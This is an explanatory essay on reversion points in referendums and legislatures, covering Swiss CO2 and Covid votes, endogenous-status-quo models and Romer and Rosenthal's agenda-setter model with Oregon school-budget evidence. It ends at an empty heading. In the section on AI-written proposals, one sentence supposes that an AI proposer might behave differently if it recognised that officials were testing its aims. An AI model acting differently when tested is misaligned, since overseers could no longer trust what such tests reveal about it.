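# Reversion points and the cost of a rejected policy proposal

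## What does it cost to reject a policy proposal?

A reversion point is the policy that applies if voters or legislators reject a proposal. It can be the law in force, last year's budget, or nothing. Economists have studied it mostly through public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum in which voters can only accept or reject a proposed budget, and shows that the amount they approve depends heavily on what they would get if they rejected it.

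The reversion point, or fallback, also determines how much people lose by rejecting a proposal. They lose only the improvement they turned down if the old law stays in force, but they lose the old law too if it expires. If a redraft follows (a new proposal on the same matter, changed in response to the rejection), the loss may last only until the redraft takes effect.

On 13 June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a full revision of the CO2 Act, as Swissinfo's *Swiss CO2 law defeated at the ballot box* reported. The revision would have raised the ceiling on the carbon levy from 120 to 210 francs a tonne and taxed airline tickets, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The existing act, which dates from 2011, stayed in force, but some of its measures were temporary. Fuel importers' duty to invest in climate projects, for example, was due to expire at the end of 2021.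 The revision would also have extended the national emissions target, so voters rejected that extension along with the new levies.

Flückiger and Ziehli (2025), in *Wie geht es nach der Ablehnung des CO2-Gesetzes an der Urne*, a chronicle from the University of Bern, trace what parliament did after voters rejected the CO2 Act. In its winter session of 2021, it passed a stopgap that extended the target and the most important measures to the end of 2024. The committee behind the stopgap left everything else out to avoid provoking another referendum. The implementing ordinance came only in May 2022, and parts of it applied retroactively from 1 January to avoid a gap. In September 2022, the government presented a redraft with no new or higher levies. According to ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading, parliament approved the new act in March 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2025,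 three and a half years after the referendum.

### Terms

A reversion rule is the law or custom that fixes the reversion point in advance. Romer and Rosenthal note that the rule is usually set by law, outside the control of whoever writes the proposal, and they give zero spending and the previous year's spending as examples. They call the reversion point the "status quo," which is a little misleading when the rule is zero, because a school that spent ten million last year would have nothing after a failed vote.

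The proposer is whoever writes the proposal that others can only accept or reject. Economists call the proposer the "agenda setter," and much of their interest in the subject comes from the proposer's ability to exploit a bad fallback.

A citizen veto lets voters block a proposal but not rewrite it. The Swiss optional referendum is a clear example. Under Article 141 of the Swiss constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, a law passed by parliament goes to a popular vote if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request one within 100 days of its publication. Voters accept or reject the whole text. Citizens who want to propose their own text must use the popular initiative, which requires 100,000 signatures and can only change the constitution. An ordinary law does not take effect before the vote. The Venice Commission, the Council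 of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, thinks this helps opponents, because voters reject a law more readily if they have not yet seen it applied.

"Sunset" can mean either an end date written into a new law or expiry as the result of a rejection. In the second sense, a sunset default is a reversion rule under which rejection or failure to renew ends an existing law or budget. Swiss emergency legislation has both kinds of sunset. According to the Swiss Parliamentary Services' *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), parliament may declare a law urgent and put it into force at once, but must then give it an end date. If the law has a basis in the constitution and is to run for more than a year, citizens can demand a vote on it afterward. If they reject it, or if the vote does not take place within a year, the law lapses after one year.

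Switzerland's June 2023 vote on the Covid-19 Act involved both kinds of sunset. Parliament had extended parts of the act until mid-2024, and the extension was already in force. A No vote would have ended those provisions about half a year earlier, in mid-December 2023, as the Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* page explained to voters. The earlier end date, which only a rejection could trigger, never took effect because 61.9 percent voted Yes, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular vote on 18.06.2023*.

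The two meanings overlap when a law with an end date comes up for renewal. If voters reject the renewal, the law expires, so the written end date becomes a sunset default. The time-limited parts of the CO2 Act were in this position in June 2021. Romer and Rosenthal use "sunset legislation" for something similar, a 1976 bill that would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years.

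### The cost formula

Let *p* be the yearly value of the rejected proposal, *s* the yearly value of the reversion point, and *r* the yearly value of whatever eventually replaces it. Let *T* be the number of years until the replacement takes effect, and *d* the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year that people have to wait for it. For the first *T* years people get *s* where they could have had *p*. From then on they get *r*. Adding up the discounted differences gives the cost of the rejection:

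$$C = \int_0^T (p-s)\,e^{-dt}\,dt + \int_T^\infty (p-r)\,e^{-dt}\,dt = (p-s)\,\frac{1-e^{-dT}}{d} + (p-r)\,\frac{e^{-dT}}{d}$$

The first term is the delay cost, the benefit lost between the rejection and the moment a replacement takes effect. The second is what people continue to lose after that, which is zero if the replacement is as good as the original. If no replacement comes, the delay is infinite and the expression reduces to (*p* − *s*)/*d*.

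Suppose the proposal is worth 10 units a year more than the existing law, and *d* is 5 percent. Suppose also that the existing law is worth 20 units a year more than no law, so the proposal's advantage grows from 10 to 30 units a year if the existing law expires.

| Yearly gap between proposal and fallback | No replacement | Equally good replacement after 4.5 years | Equally good replacement after six months |
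|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (old law stays) | 200 | about 40 | about 5 |
| 30 (old law expires) | 600 | about 121 | about 15 |

Expiry triples the cost in every column. Shortening the delay from four and a half years to six months cuts it by a factor of about eight. With these numbers, losing the old law for six months (15) costs less than keeping it while waiting four and a half years for something better (40). A mild reversion rule can therefore cost more than a harsh one if redrafts take much longer.

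The table generously assumes that the replacement is as good as the original. Suppose instead that the redraft arrives after 4.5 years and is worth 4 a year less than the original. The second term then adds about 64 to the loss of 40 from delay, so most of the loss comes from the weaker text. Supporters of the rejected Swiss act could describe their position this way, since the redraft left the levy ceiling at 120 francs. The act's opponents would use different numbers, since they presumably thought it was worse than the old law and saw its rejection as a gain.

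The formula covers that case as well, because the cost can be negative. If the proposal is worth 10 a year *less* than the fallback and nothing replaces it, rejecting it costs −200, which is to say it saves 200. The cost also turns negative when the proposal beats the fallback but the redraft beats the proposal by enough. Setting *C* below zero and rearranging gives the condition:

$$r - p > (p-s)\,(e^{dT}-1)$$

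With a gap of 10, a redraft that takes 4.5 years has to be worth at least 2.5 a year more than the original to make up for the wait. A redraft that takes six months has to be worth only about 0.25 a year more. If the old law has expired in the meantime and the gap is 30, those thresholds rise to about 7.6 and 0.76.

So a voter may have good reason to reject a proposal that is better than the existing law. No voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model would do this, because there is no second round and each voter says Yes to anything at least as good as the fallback. Once a redraft is possible, it makes sense to compare the proposal with having the fallback for a while and then whatever comes next.

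### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that *p*, *s* and *r* stay constant forever, but few policies last that long. If the rejected proposal would have run for only nine years, the loss with no replacement falls from 200 to about 72. The Covid-19 vote is an extreme case. A No could have lost only about half a year of the provisions' value, since they were going to end in mid-2024 anyway.

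Irreversible harm is a more serious omission. In the formula a delay is over once the replacement arrives, and an equally good replacement leaves nothing further to lose. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Revision des CO2-Gesetzes für die Zeit nach 2024* (2022), the dispatch with which the Swiss executive sent the redrafted climate law to parliament, warns that continued emissions make tipping effects with grave and irreversible consequences more likely. Losses of that kind go on after *T*, however good the second law is. (How much of this one could pin on a delay in one small country is another matter.)

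Deadlines cause a related problem. Switzerland had committed to halving its emissions from their 1990 level by 2030 and to keeping them 35 percent below that level on average over 2021–2030. According to the Federal Council, the rejection left the country without the legal basis to meet these commitments, and the extended measures were not enough. An average target is especially hard to meet after a delay, because every slow year at the start has to be made up later. When the redraft came up for debate, Gabriela Suter, a Social Democratic member of parliament, similarly argued that modest cuts before 2030 would mean stricter and more expensive measures afterward. If that is right, the same text is worth less when it arrives late, and *r* falls as *T* grows.

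Redrafting and voting also have a cost, which one could add to the formula as a lump sum. After the June 2021 vote, the Swiss government held a public consultation of three and a half months and wrote a 131-page dispatch, and both chambers of parliament then debated the bill. The cost of such work may be negligible compared with a loss of 200. But it matters more as faster redrafts reduce the delay cost, and it could easily exceed a delay cost of 5.

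The last omission is uncertainty about *p*. Because the cost is linear in *p*, a voter who is unsure can use its expected value. Take a proposal with a three-in-four chance of being worth 10 a year more than the fallback and a one-in-four chance of being worth 30 less. The expected gap is zero, and so is the expected cost of rejecting it for good. But suppose people would find out within six months which it was. Rejecting the policy, waiting, and then adopting it only if it proves good would gain about 146 on average compared with adopting it permanently now. This advantage depends on the policy being hard to undo, because if people could just as easily adopt it first and repeal it after six months if it proved bad, the two approaches would have the same expected value.

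This assumes that voters can estimate *p*, and they may not be able to when the proposer knows far more than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government rely on a rough parity of understanding between a government and the people it governs. Even the undemanding view that people may trust an authority on its track record requires that they can assess the record. Rost is writing about superintelligent AI, and thinks people may be unable to assess its record.

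### When an AI system writes the proposal

AI-authored policy is a law, rule or budget whose text and main choices come from an AI system, with people deciding whether it takes effect. Current practice mostly falls short of this. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) lists legislators in Arizona, New York and Congress who have disclosed using AI to draft all or part of a bill. Maggy Krell, the California lawmaker in the headline, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking but still allow it for research and analysis. The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni similarly distinguishes supplying knowledge to a legislature from exercising legislative judgment, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026). AI-authored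 policy deliberately lets AI exercise that judgment and relies on the citizens' final decision to make up for it.

Slater (2025) makes the case for wanting both halves in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*. Slater imagines an AI system called Landru whose policies everyone agrees are far better than those of politicians, and argues that a society that simply hands its decisions to Landru still gives up something valuable, because its members no longer authorize what happens to them. The remedy is to have the public vote regularly and to tell it why the system favors one policy over the alternatives.

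The arrangement depends on what happens after a No, which Slater does not discuss. Suppose that Landru's proposals are better than the existing law by 10 a year. If every rejection costs the full 200, voters who doubt a proposal must either approve it against their judgment or give up the benefits for which they wanted the system. A Yes given under that pressure authorizes rather little. If a rejection costs 5, because an equally good redraft takes effect within six months, voters can refuse what they dislike or do not understand and still get most of the system's benefits. But a proposer who can return within months might wear the voters down. That would matter on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, which Rost applies to AI, because it holds that people are free only if they have effective control over whoever governs them.

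## What happens when the old law stays in force?

In most democracies a law stays in force until someone changes it, so voters who reject a proposal usually keep what they had. This reversion rule is mild on the day of the vote but can become harmful later, because the old law may fit worse each year as circumstances change.

### How old laws age

Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call this loss of fit "policy decay." One of their examples is the traffic rules that American cities had when cars arrived in the early twentieth century. Those rules weren't written for cars, and traffic deaths soared. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025), they add a newer example, the twentieth-century copyright laws that now apply rather badly to the training of large language models.

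An old law left in force can decay, which hurts everyone, or drift, in which case some people gain what others lose. A minimum wage fixed in dollars drifts because inflation lowers its real value, which hurts workers and benefits employers. In the cost formula, decay widens the gap between proposal and fallback (*p* − *s*) for everyone, while drift widens it for some and narrows it for others. The people who gain from drift therefore have a reason to block any update.

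Suppose the gap starts at 10 a year, as in the earlier table, but widens by 2 every year instead of staying constant. If an equally good replacement takes effect after six months, the cost of the rejection rises only from 4.9 to 5.2. If the replacement takes four and a half years, the cost rises from 40 to 58. If there is never a replacement, it rises from 200 to 1,000.

These figures assume that the rejected law would have kept its value while the old one lost it. In Callander and Martin's model, however, every law starts to lose quality as soon as it passes, so a new law and an old one would decline at the same rate and the gap between them would stay at 10. The gap between the old law and a newly written one would grow over time. Ageing therefore raises the cost of rejecting next year's proposal, but it raises the cost of rejecting this year's only if this year's proposal would have aged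 more slowly than the old law, perhaps because it is easier to update. Some old laws may improve for a while, as officials learn to administer them more cheaply.

In the simplest version of the 2016 model, politicians immediately repair a law whose decay hurts everyone. But if one side learns of the damage before the other, they sometimes reject deals and let the decay build up, and this is more likely when the damage comes slowly than in a sudden crisis. The 2025 model adds an electoral motive for delay, because voters blame whoever is in power and the opposition can gain by leaving the problem unsolved. Callander and Martin point to the US border security bill of 2024, which contained concessions that Republicans had long wanted. Senate Republicans blocked it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden's campaign. Parties that campaign for a No in a referendum often have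 offices to win too, although individual voters do not.

### Today's law is tomorrow's fallback

When a proposal passes, it takes effect and becomes the reversion point for the next decision. Economists call this an endogenous status quo because earlier decisions, not an outside rule, set the fallback. Anyone who votes Yes is therefore choosing both a policy for now and what everyone will get later if they cannot agree on a change.

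Take a tax that a government proposes in a crisis. For the voter who decides the outcome, the tax is worth +2 this year. Next year the crisis will be over and the tax will be worth −5. There is a 50 percent chance that somebody will block its repeal. If the tax is permanent, the voter expects

$$2 - 0.5 \times 5 = -0.5$$

and rejects it. If the same tax ends automatically after a year, the voter gets +2 and accepts it.

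Rejecting the permanent tax leaves the voter worse off by 2 this year but better off by 0.5 over both years. The voter doesn't object to the tax as a response to the crisis, only to having it as next year's fallback, and would accept even the permanent version if the chance of a blocked repeal were below 40 percent. Swiss voters have some reason to think this way about ordinary laws, since they depend on parliament to propose a repeal.

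*A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (Baron 1996) presents an early model of an endogenous status quo, in which a legislature decides by majority on a program such as an entitlement. The program eventually settles where the median legislator wants it. Until then, legislators choose the current program partly to limit how far a later legislature can move it.

Voters may also reject an improvement because it would make a bigger one harder to pass. A partial reform leaves people less unhappy with the law in force, and so less willing to accept a drastic change. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, show that a veto player who looks ahead may for such reasons reject a proposal that a short-sighted one would accept, though the reverse can also happen. In 1969 the British Labour government tried to restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers in the House of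 Lords and weaken the chamber's power to delay bills. Left-wing Labour members around Michael Foot, who wanted to abolish the chamber, helped defeat the plan because they feared that a reformed House of Lords would look more legitimate and last longer. Most hereditary peers then kept their seats for another thirty years, and the House of Lords still exists.

In 2009, a coalition of American renewable-energy campaigners opposed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions because it worried that the public would think the problem was solved if the bill passed. Someone who compared the bill only with the existing law would have to conclude that the campaigners were against cutting emissions.

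### Why the parties vote as if they were further apart

The tax example assumed a 50 percent chance of a blocked repeal. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) explains why such blocking happens. In its basic model, two players choose between two policies, left and right, in each of infinitely many periods. The current policy stays in force unless both agree to change it. Random changes in circumstances shift both players' preferences, so each sometimes prefers left and sometimes right, but one player is always further to the right than the other.

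Let *θ* be what a player gains from the right-hand policy this period, with −*θ* the payoff from the left-hand one. Let *V(R)* and *V(L)* be the value to that player of entering the next period with right or left as the fallback, and let *δ* be the discount factor, the weight on next period's payoffs relative to this period's. The player votes for right if

$$\theta + \delta V(R) > -\theta + \delta V(L), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \theta > c = \frac{\delta}{2}\,[V(L) - V(R)].$$

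A player who cared only about the present would use a cutoff *c* of zero and vote for whichever policy was better that day. A player who looks ahead shifts the cutoff because the fallback will matter in later periods, but only when the two players disagree. When they do, the right-leaning player is always the one who wants right, so that player wants right as the fallback and votes for it a little too readily. The other player does the same for left, even if both prefer right on average.

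Each player's bias increases the other's. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, the players' real preferences differ in 34 percent of periods. If each expects the other to vote sincerely, both shift their cutoffs, and under the paper's formula disagreement rises to about 43 percent. More disagreement makes the fallback last longer and matter more, so both shift again, to about 49 percent. Dziuda and Loeper report that the votes eventually differ in 77 percent of periods. Iterating their equations until they settle seems to give about 86 percent, so the reported figure is, if anything, too low. Players who are patient enough and far enough apart almost always vote against each other, and policy stops responding to circumstances. One player will sometimes veto a change that both currently prefer.

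The bias disappears if a single player can decide alone, as the median voter does under simple majority rule. Under a citizen veto, the median voter can't repeal a law alone, even though voters decide by majority, because someone must first propose the repeal. A proposer and a median voter with different preferences must therefore agree.

Making a law hard to repeal can keep it from passing. Dziuda and Loeper give an example with three voters, in which a majority can introduce a new policy but only a unanimous vote can bring back the old one. If the voters ignored the future, the old policy would be in force 55 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 69 percent if a simple majority could change the policy in either direction. When the voters look ahead, the old policy is in force 99.96 percent of the time, because the voter who might regret the new policy hardly ever risks adopting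 it.

Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is to keep today's decision from determining tomorrow's fallback, so that people can vote on present merits. Laws that end automatically have this effect, provided that every law of the same kind has an end date and nobody has to bargain over adding one. They mention 24 US states that automatically terminate certain agencies, boards or commissions unless the legislature renews them. In an earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) also consider a more drastic remedy, and find cases in which the bias does so much damage that each player would rather give up the veto and let the other decide everything.

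The result in favor of end dates has limits. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some predetermined fallback always gives the players a combined payoff at least as high as the endogenous status quo does, but this fallback may have to vary with circumstances. If it must always be the same, the endogenous status quo can do better, though only slightly in their example. The result also depends on someone choosing the best fallback available. An automatic end date makes "no law" the fallback, which is more suitable for a crisis tax than for a criminal code.

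### Why an inefficient law can be easier to pass

Legislators who fear getting stuck with a law may prefer a worse one they can repeal later. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2018) uses this to explain why governments often regulate pollution with technology standards even though economists on the left and right recommend a tax.

The tax example also fits the two-period model. Suppose a party skeptical of intervention would gain 2 from a carbon tax this year. There is a 50 percent chance of a recession next year, in which case the party would lose 5 from the tax. The other party wants the tax even in a recession and would block its repeal. The skeptics' expected payoff from the tax is therefore 2 − (0.5 × 5) = −0.5, so they veto it.

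Now suppose a technology standard would do the same job at a higher cost to both parties, so that the skeptics gain only 1.5 this year. In a recession, even the party that favors intervention would rather have no policy than this standard, so it has no reason to defend it. If it has the right to make the proposal that year, it will replace the standard with the tax. Otherwise the skeptics will propose a repeal and get it. With an even chance of either, the skeptics expect

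$$1.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 0.25$$

and accept the standard. Both parties are better off than if they had done nothing. This is bad news for anyone who hopes that a rejection will lead to an improved text: the replacement may pass because it is worse.

In this small example, both parties would do even better with a carbon tax that expires after one year. Austen-Smith and colleagues concede that end dates seem to remove the need for inefficient laws, but they give an example in which the need remains. They leave a full analysis to others.

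They expect inefficient laws to be most common where circumstances are volatile and the parties are moderately far apart. Parties that nearly agree will also agree on when to repeal an efficient law, and parties that are very far apart will fight over repealing even an inefficient one. They suggest, for example, that some Republicans may have blocked a market-based climate policy under President Obama because they expected regulation in its place and thought regulation would be easier to undo. That is possible, but Republicans had simpler reasons to oppose a carbon price. The finding that austerity based on spending cuts lasts longer than austerity based on tax increases is somewhat better evidence. It fits the theory if spending cuts are more efficient, which economists still dispute.

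### The case for permanence

Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) argue in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* that letting a program continue by default can be good. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget every year between a public good and benefits for their own supporters. One party proposes a division, and the other can only accept or reject it. A rejection reduces spending on the public good to zero if that spending is yearly, but keeps it at last year's amount if it is permanent.

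With yearly spending, the party in power can choose the amount it prefers, because the other party would accept almost any amount to avoid having no public good at all. The party in power therefore ignores the benefit to the other party and spends too little. With permanent spending, a party that may soon lose power has a reason to spend more now as insurance, because its successor will need its consent to cut the program.

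Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2012), in the working version of the paper, give formulas that can be used to calculate an example. Suppose one party gives the public good a weight of 0.30 and the other gives it 0.25, which makes 55 percent of the budget the efficient amount. Suppose also that next year's benefits count 90 percent as much as this year's and that each party has an even chance of proposing every year. Under yearly spending, the public good gets 30 or 25 percent of the budget, depending on which party is in power. Under permanent spending, a program that starts small settles at about 54.5 percent. Even the party that cares less about the public good is better off on average under permanent spending.

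This depends on turnover in power. In the model, a party that is certain to stay in power has nothing to insure against, so it goes back to spending its preferred amount if the program starts small. Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska likewise find in *Bargaining Over Taxes and Entitlements* that rules of this kind benefit society when power alternates often, but can do worse than setting spending afresh each year when one side tends to stay in office. If a single AI system wrote every proposal, there would be no turnover to encourage restraint.

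The argument also relies on the public good's value never changing, whereas changing values cause all the problems in Dziuda and Loeper's model. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent program may spend too much in years when the public good is worth less. A later paper by Bowen, Chen and colleagues, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, finds that purely permanent and purely yearly spending are both typically inefficient, and includes end dates among the possible remedies.

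Suppose we change the tax example so that the tax will be worth either +5 or −5 next year, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will block any attempt to repeal a permanent tax or renew an expired one. If *q* is the chance that the tax will still be useful, the permanent version is worth 5*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) next year and the one-year version is worth 2.5*q*. The permanent version is better if *q* is above one half. So the case for an end date is strong for a crisis measure and weak for something like a pension system, which people will probably still want next year.

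### Evidence from the Swiss cantons

These models describe a few imaginary players, and it is hard to observe anyone's fear of a future fallback. In the Swiss cantons, though, researchers can at least measure whether voters' veto power keeps old laws in force. A mandatory legislative referendum puts new laws to a popular vote without anyone having to collect signatures. About half the cantons still have one for certain legislative changes, according to the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau's *National and cantonal referendums in comparison*. Others abolished theirs in different years.

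Luechinger and Schelker, in *The Political Determinants of Regulation*, collected more than a century of cantonal legislation to study the effect of these abolitions. Because the cantons acted at different times, they can compare a canton that has just dropped the mandatory referendum with others that still have it in the same year. This helps separate the effect of the referendum from events that affected the whole country, such as a war or a new federal law. They measure regulatory activity by the number of statutes or pages that a canton newly enacted, amended or abolished, and find that the mandatory referendum reduces this activity.

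This is decent evidence that voters' veto power slows legal change, though the cantons chose when to abolish their mandatory referendums. If some did so because they were about to legislate more anyway, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Cantons that abolish the mandatory vote generally keep an optional one, so the study mostly measures the effect of making a vote automatic rather than optional. Removing the citizen veto entirely could have a larger effect.

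The study provides much less evidence about lost good policy. Suppose the referendum prevents ten new statutes a year. The count falls by ten whether each would have been worth 10 units a year more than the old law or 10 units less. The measure also includes abolished statutes, so part of the drop may come from bad old laws that nobody repealed. A parliament can also respond to a mandatory vote by combining several changes in one bill or by not proposing them. If a bill was never written, there is no text to evaluate, and a lower count does not show whether voters rejected good laws, politicians avoided controversial ones, or both sides protected their preferred fallback, as Dziuda and Loeper would predict.

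Luechinger and Schelker also set out to use the change in regulatory activity to estimate how regulation affects the economy. Their estimate could come closer to measuring the value of what was lost, but only if the referendum affects the economy through regulation alone. This is doubtful, since voters who can veto regulations may also veto laws on taxes and spending. Economic outcomes would also leave out much of what people want from regulation, such as cleaner air. To find out how much good policy is lost when voters reject a bill, a researcher would have to follow individual rejected bills and record what replaced each one, how long that took, and whether the replacement was better.

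## Can a proposer use a bad fallback to win approval?

A bad fallback can hurt voters even if they never reject a proposal. Voters will approve a proposal they dislike if they dislike the fallback more, so a proposer who knows this can ask for more than voters want to give. Romer and Rosenthal worked out how much more, and later had a chance to test the idea on school-budget votes in Oregon and New York.

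### The take-it-or-leave-it model

In their model, a public agency such as a school board proposes a budget for the coming year. If at least half the voters vote Yes, the agency gets that budget. Otherwise, it gets the fallback.

The agency wants to spend as much as possible. Its motive need not be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely value extra schooling more than most residents do. Romer and Rosenthal add that people also enjoy running an agency with a large budget. The agency knows what every voter wants, everybody votes, and nobody thinks about what might happen after a rejection.

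Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has an ideal amount of spending and likes a budget less the further it moves from that amount in either direction. To keep the numbers simple, suppose preferences are also symmetric, so a budget 20 too high is as bad as one 20 too low.

Let *m* be a voter's ideal budget, *F* the fallback budget and *E* the proposed one. If the fallback is too low for this voter and the proposal too high, the voter says Yes when the proposal misses the ideal by no more than the fallback does:

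$$E - m \le m - F, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad E \le 2m - F.$$

The median voter, whose ideal budget has as many voters' ideals above it as below, decides the outcome. If that ideal is 100, the agency can get the following budgets.

| Fallback | Resulting budget | Excess over the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 130 | 130 (no larger budget can pass) | 30 |

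When the fallback is below 100, lowering it by one unit raises the budget by one unit. When the fallback is 100 or higher, a majority prefers it to any larger budget, so the agency gains nothing by proposing more. The agency also has no reason to propose less, so a fallback of 130 results in a budget of 130.

Suppose five voters have ideal budgets of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and the fallback is 40. The agency proposes 160. The three voters with ideals of 100 or more are at least as close to 160 as to 40, so they vote Yes and the budget passes. Yet all five would have preferred 140. Romer and Rosenthal point out that whenever the fallback is bad enough, a majority can approve a budget that every voter considers too large.

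At the largest budget that can pass, the median voter is as well off as under the fallback, so *p* equals *s* in the cost formula and the cost of rejection is zero for this voter. But the median voter is much worse off than with a budget of 100, and the cost of rejection doesn't include that loss.

Romer and Rosenthal prove that, with single-peaked preferences and the same tax rules for both options, lowering a fallback that is already below the median ideal never reduces the approved budget. This holds even if preferences aren't symmetric, since symmetry affects only the amounts. If parents think having no schools is far worse than spending twice the ideal amount on them, a fallback of zero could get the agency more than 200.

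The result also applies to policies other than budgets. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one. Yet standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building at all, doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. An old law that no longer works well gives a proposer the same kind of advantage.

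### What happens if voters expect a redraft

The threat is strongest if voters believe that a rejection will leave them with the fallback for good. Suppose that the vote is on a permanent budget, that the fallback is 0, and that voters expect a budget of exactly 100 to follow some time after a No. Let a budget of 100 be worth 100 a year to the median voter, and let each unit above or below it reduce that value by 1. With the same 5 percent discount rate as before, the median voter will accept any budget up to

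$$E = 200 - 100\,e^{-0.05\,T},$$

where *T* is the wait in years. With no replacement, the agency can get 200. If the replacement takes four and a half years, it can get about 120, and if the replacement takes six months, only about 102.5.

A fast redraft would therefore remove nearly all of the agency's power, even with the worst possible fallback. But somebody has to offer the budget of 100, and an agency that wants to spend more has no reason to offer it unless it expects voters to keep rejecting its proposals.

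### Why voters can gain by giving up part of their veto

Suppose residents must approve every dollar that a school board spends. The fallback is then zero, and the board gets 200, even though the rule sounds like strong protection. Now suppose the law lets the board levy 80 without their approval. The fallback rises to 80, and the board can get only 120. Every voter whose ideal budget is below 160 is better off, because 160 is halfway between the two budgets.

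Romer and Rosenthal call this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical." The explanation is that voters can't use a veto over the first 80 without badly damaging their own schools, so the board has little to fear from it. (For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warn that sunset laws may strengthen agencies instead of restraining them.)

Voters can also give up too much of their veto. If the board can levy 130 without a vote, voters will get 130. The median voter would still prefer this to a full veto with a fallback below 70, which would lead to a budget above 130. The best fallback in this model is whatever the median voter wants, but a law that fixes an amount years in advance is unlikely to match it.

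### What if the proposer wants what voters want?

A board that shares the median voter's aim proposes 100 whatever the fallback is. The proposal always wins, since 100 is the median voter's ideal. The fallback affects only the margin. Everyone with an ideal above 50 votes for 100 if the fallback is 0, but only those with ideals above 90 do if it is 80.

Many proposers fall between this board and one that wants unlimited spending. *When Voters Make Laws* (Garrett and McCubbins, 2008) describes a hypothetical water agency whose ideal is just within the range that voters will accept, so it can propose exactly what it wants. If that is 120, a fallback of 80 is bad enough for voters to approve it, and a worse fallback gains the agency nothing. The most harm an agency can do to voters therefore depends on both the fallback and how far the agency's aims are from theirs.

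A proposer who wants less than voters do can exploit a fallback that is too high. If the fallback were 140, a board that wanted to spend as little as possible could cut the budget to 60, because the median voter would find 60 no worse than 140.

One way to learn about a proposer's aims is to change the fallback and see whether the proposal changes too. If the proposer is an AI system, officials could do this before any vote by requesting drafts under several fallbacks, although a system that recognized the test might not respond as it normally would.

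A proposer can also try to change who decides. Garrett and McCubbins study local bond votes in California, which generally need a two-thirds majority. A higher threshold should restrain the proposer. If the budget in the five-voter example needed four votes instead of three, the agency would have to satisfy the voter with an ideal of 80, and could get only 120 instead of 160. But officials can choose an election date when turnout will favor them. In San Diego County, the Tri-City Medical District lost two hospital bond votes, with about 65 percent support in the second. It then considered redrawing its boundaries to take in residents more likely to vote Yes.

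### Oregon's 1916 tax bases

Oregon's reversion rule was almost ideal for testing the model. Without a vote, a school district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year, so each dollar spent in 1916 allowed a levy of about $25 by 1971. Some districts therefore had a generous fallback, while many others had a fallback of zero, however large their schools had become.

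The people who ran a district's schools in the 1970s had no control over what it spent in 1916. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the fallback from what superintendents and voters in the 1970s wanted, though districts that spent heavily on schools in 1916 may have differed from their neighbors in other lasting ways.

The threat of closure was real: voters' refusals closed Oregon schools nine times between 1976 and 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Education Week (1983) reported that the Junction City district closed a high school in October 1983 after voters refused a $3.45 million levy toward its $6.2 million budget. The federal government had named the school one of the best in the country. Schools in Lincoln County had shut for two weeks that September, until voters passed a levy. In an earlier case, schools in the small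 town of Eagle Point closed on 15 October after voters rejected five budgets of nearly $5 million each, according to Marmon, a TIME correspondent who visited the town.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, used budgets from 111 Oregon districts for the 1971–72 school year to estimate how much the threat of closed schools was worth to school boards. They reasoned that all fallbacks too small to keep the schools open are equally frightening, because the schools would close whether the district had $50 per student or $150. They called the smallest amount that would keep schools open the "threat threshold." They then looked for the fallback amount at which proposed budgets shifted, after adjusting for income, local tax shares and family size.

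They put the threshold at about $211 per student, compared with an average first proposal of $957. Districts just below the threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. With only 111 districts, the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent. Both groups also had low fallbacks, so the comparison doesn't measure how far either group's proposals exceeded what its median voter wanted.

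The simple model predicts that, above the threshold, proposals fall as the fallback rises toward the median voter's ideal. In Oregon they rose slightly, by just under 2 percent for every 10 percent increase in the fallback. Ladha and colleagues had not expected a clear relationship in either direction, because Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) had found that the model's prediction becomes ambiguous when turnout is uncertain. Selection may also explain part of the increase, since a district with a generous fallback calls a vote only if it wants to spend even more. The Oregon estimates support the claim that boards could exploit the threat of closure, but not the prediction that each extra dollar of fallback lowers the proposed budget by a dollar.

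Separate evidence suggests that boards wanted large budgets. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report that Oregon districts that held no vote spent more than 99 percent of what they could levy without one. Portland's fallback, for example, was so high that the district usually didn't hold a referendum. If boards had been trying to give median voters what they wanted, some would presumably have spent well below the limit.

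### Why budgets failed

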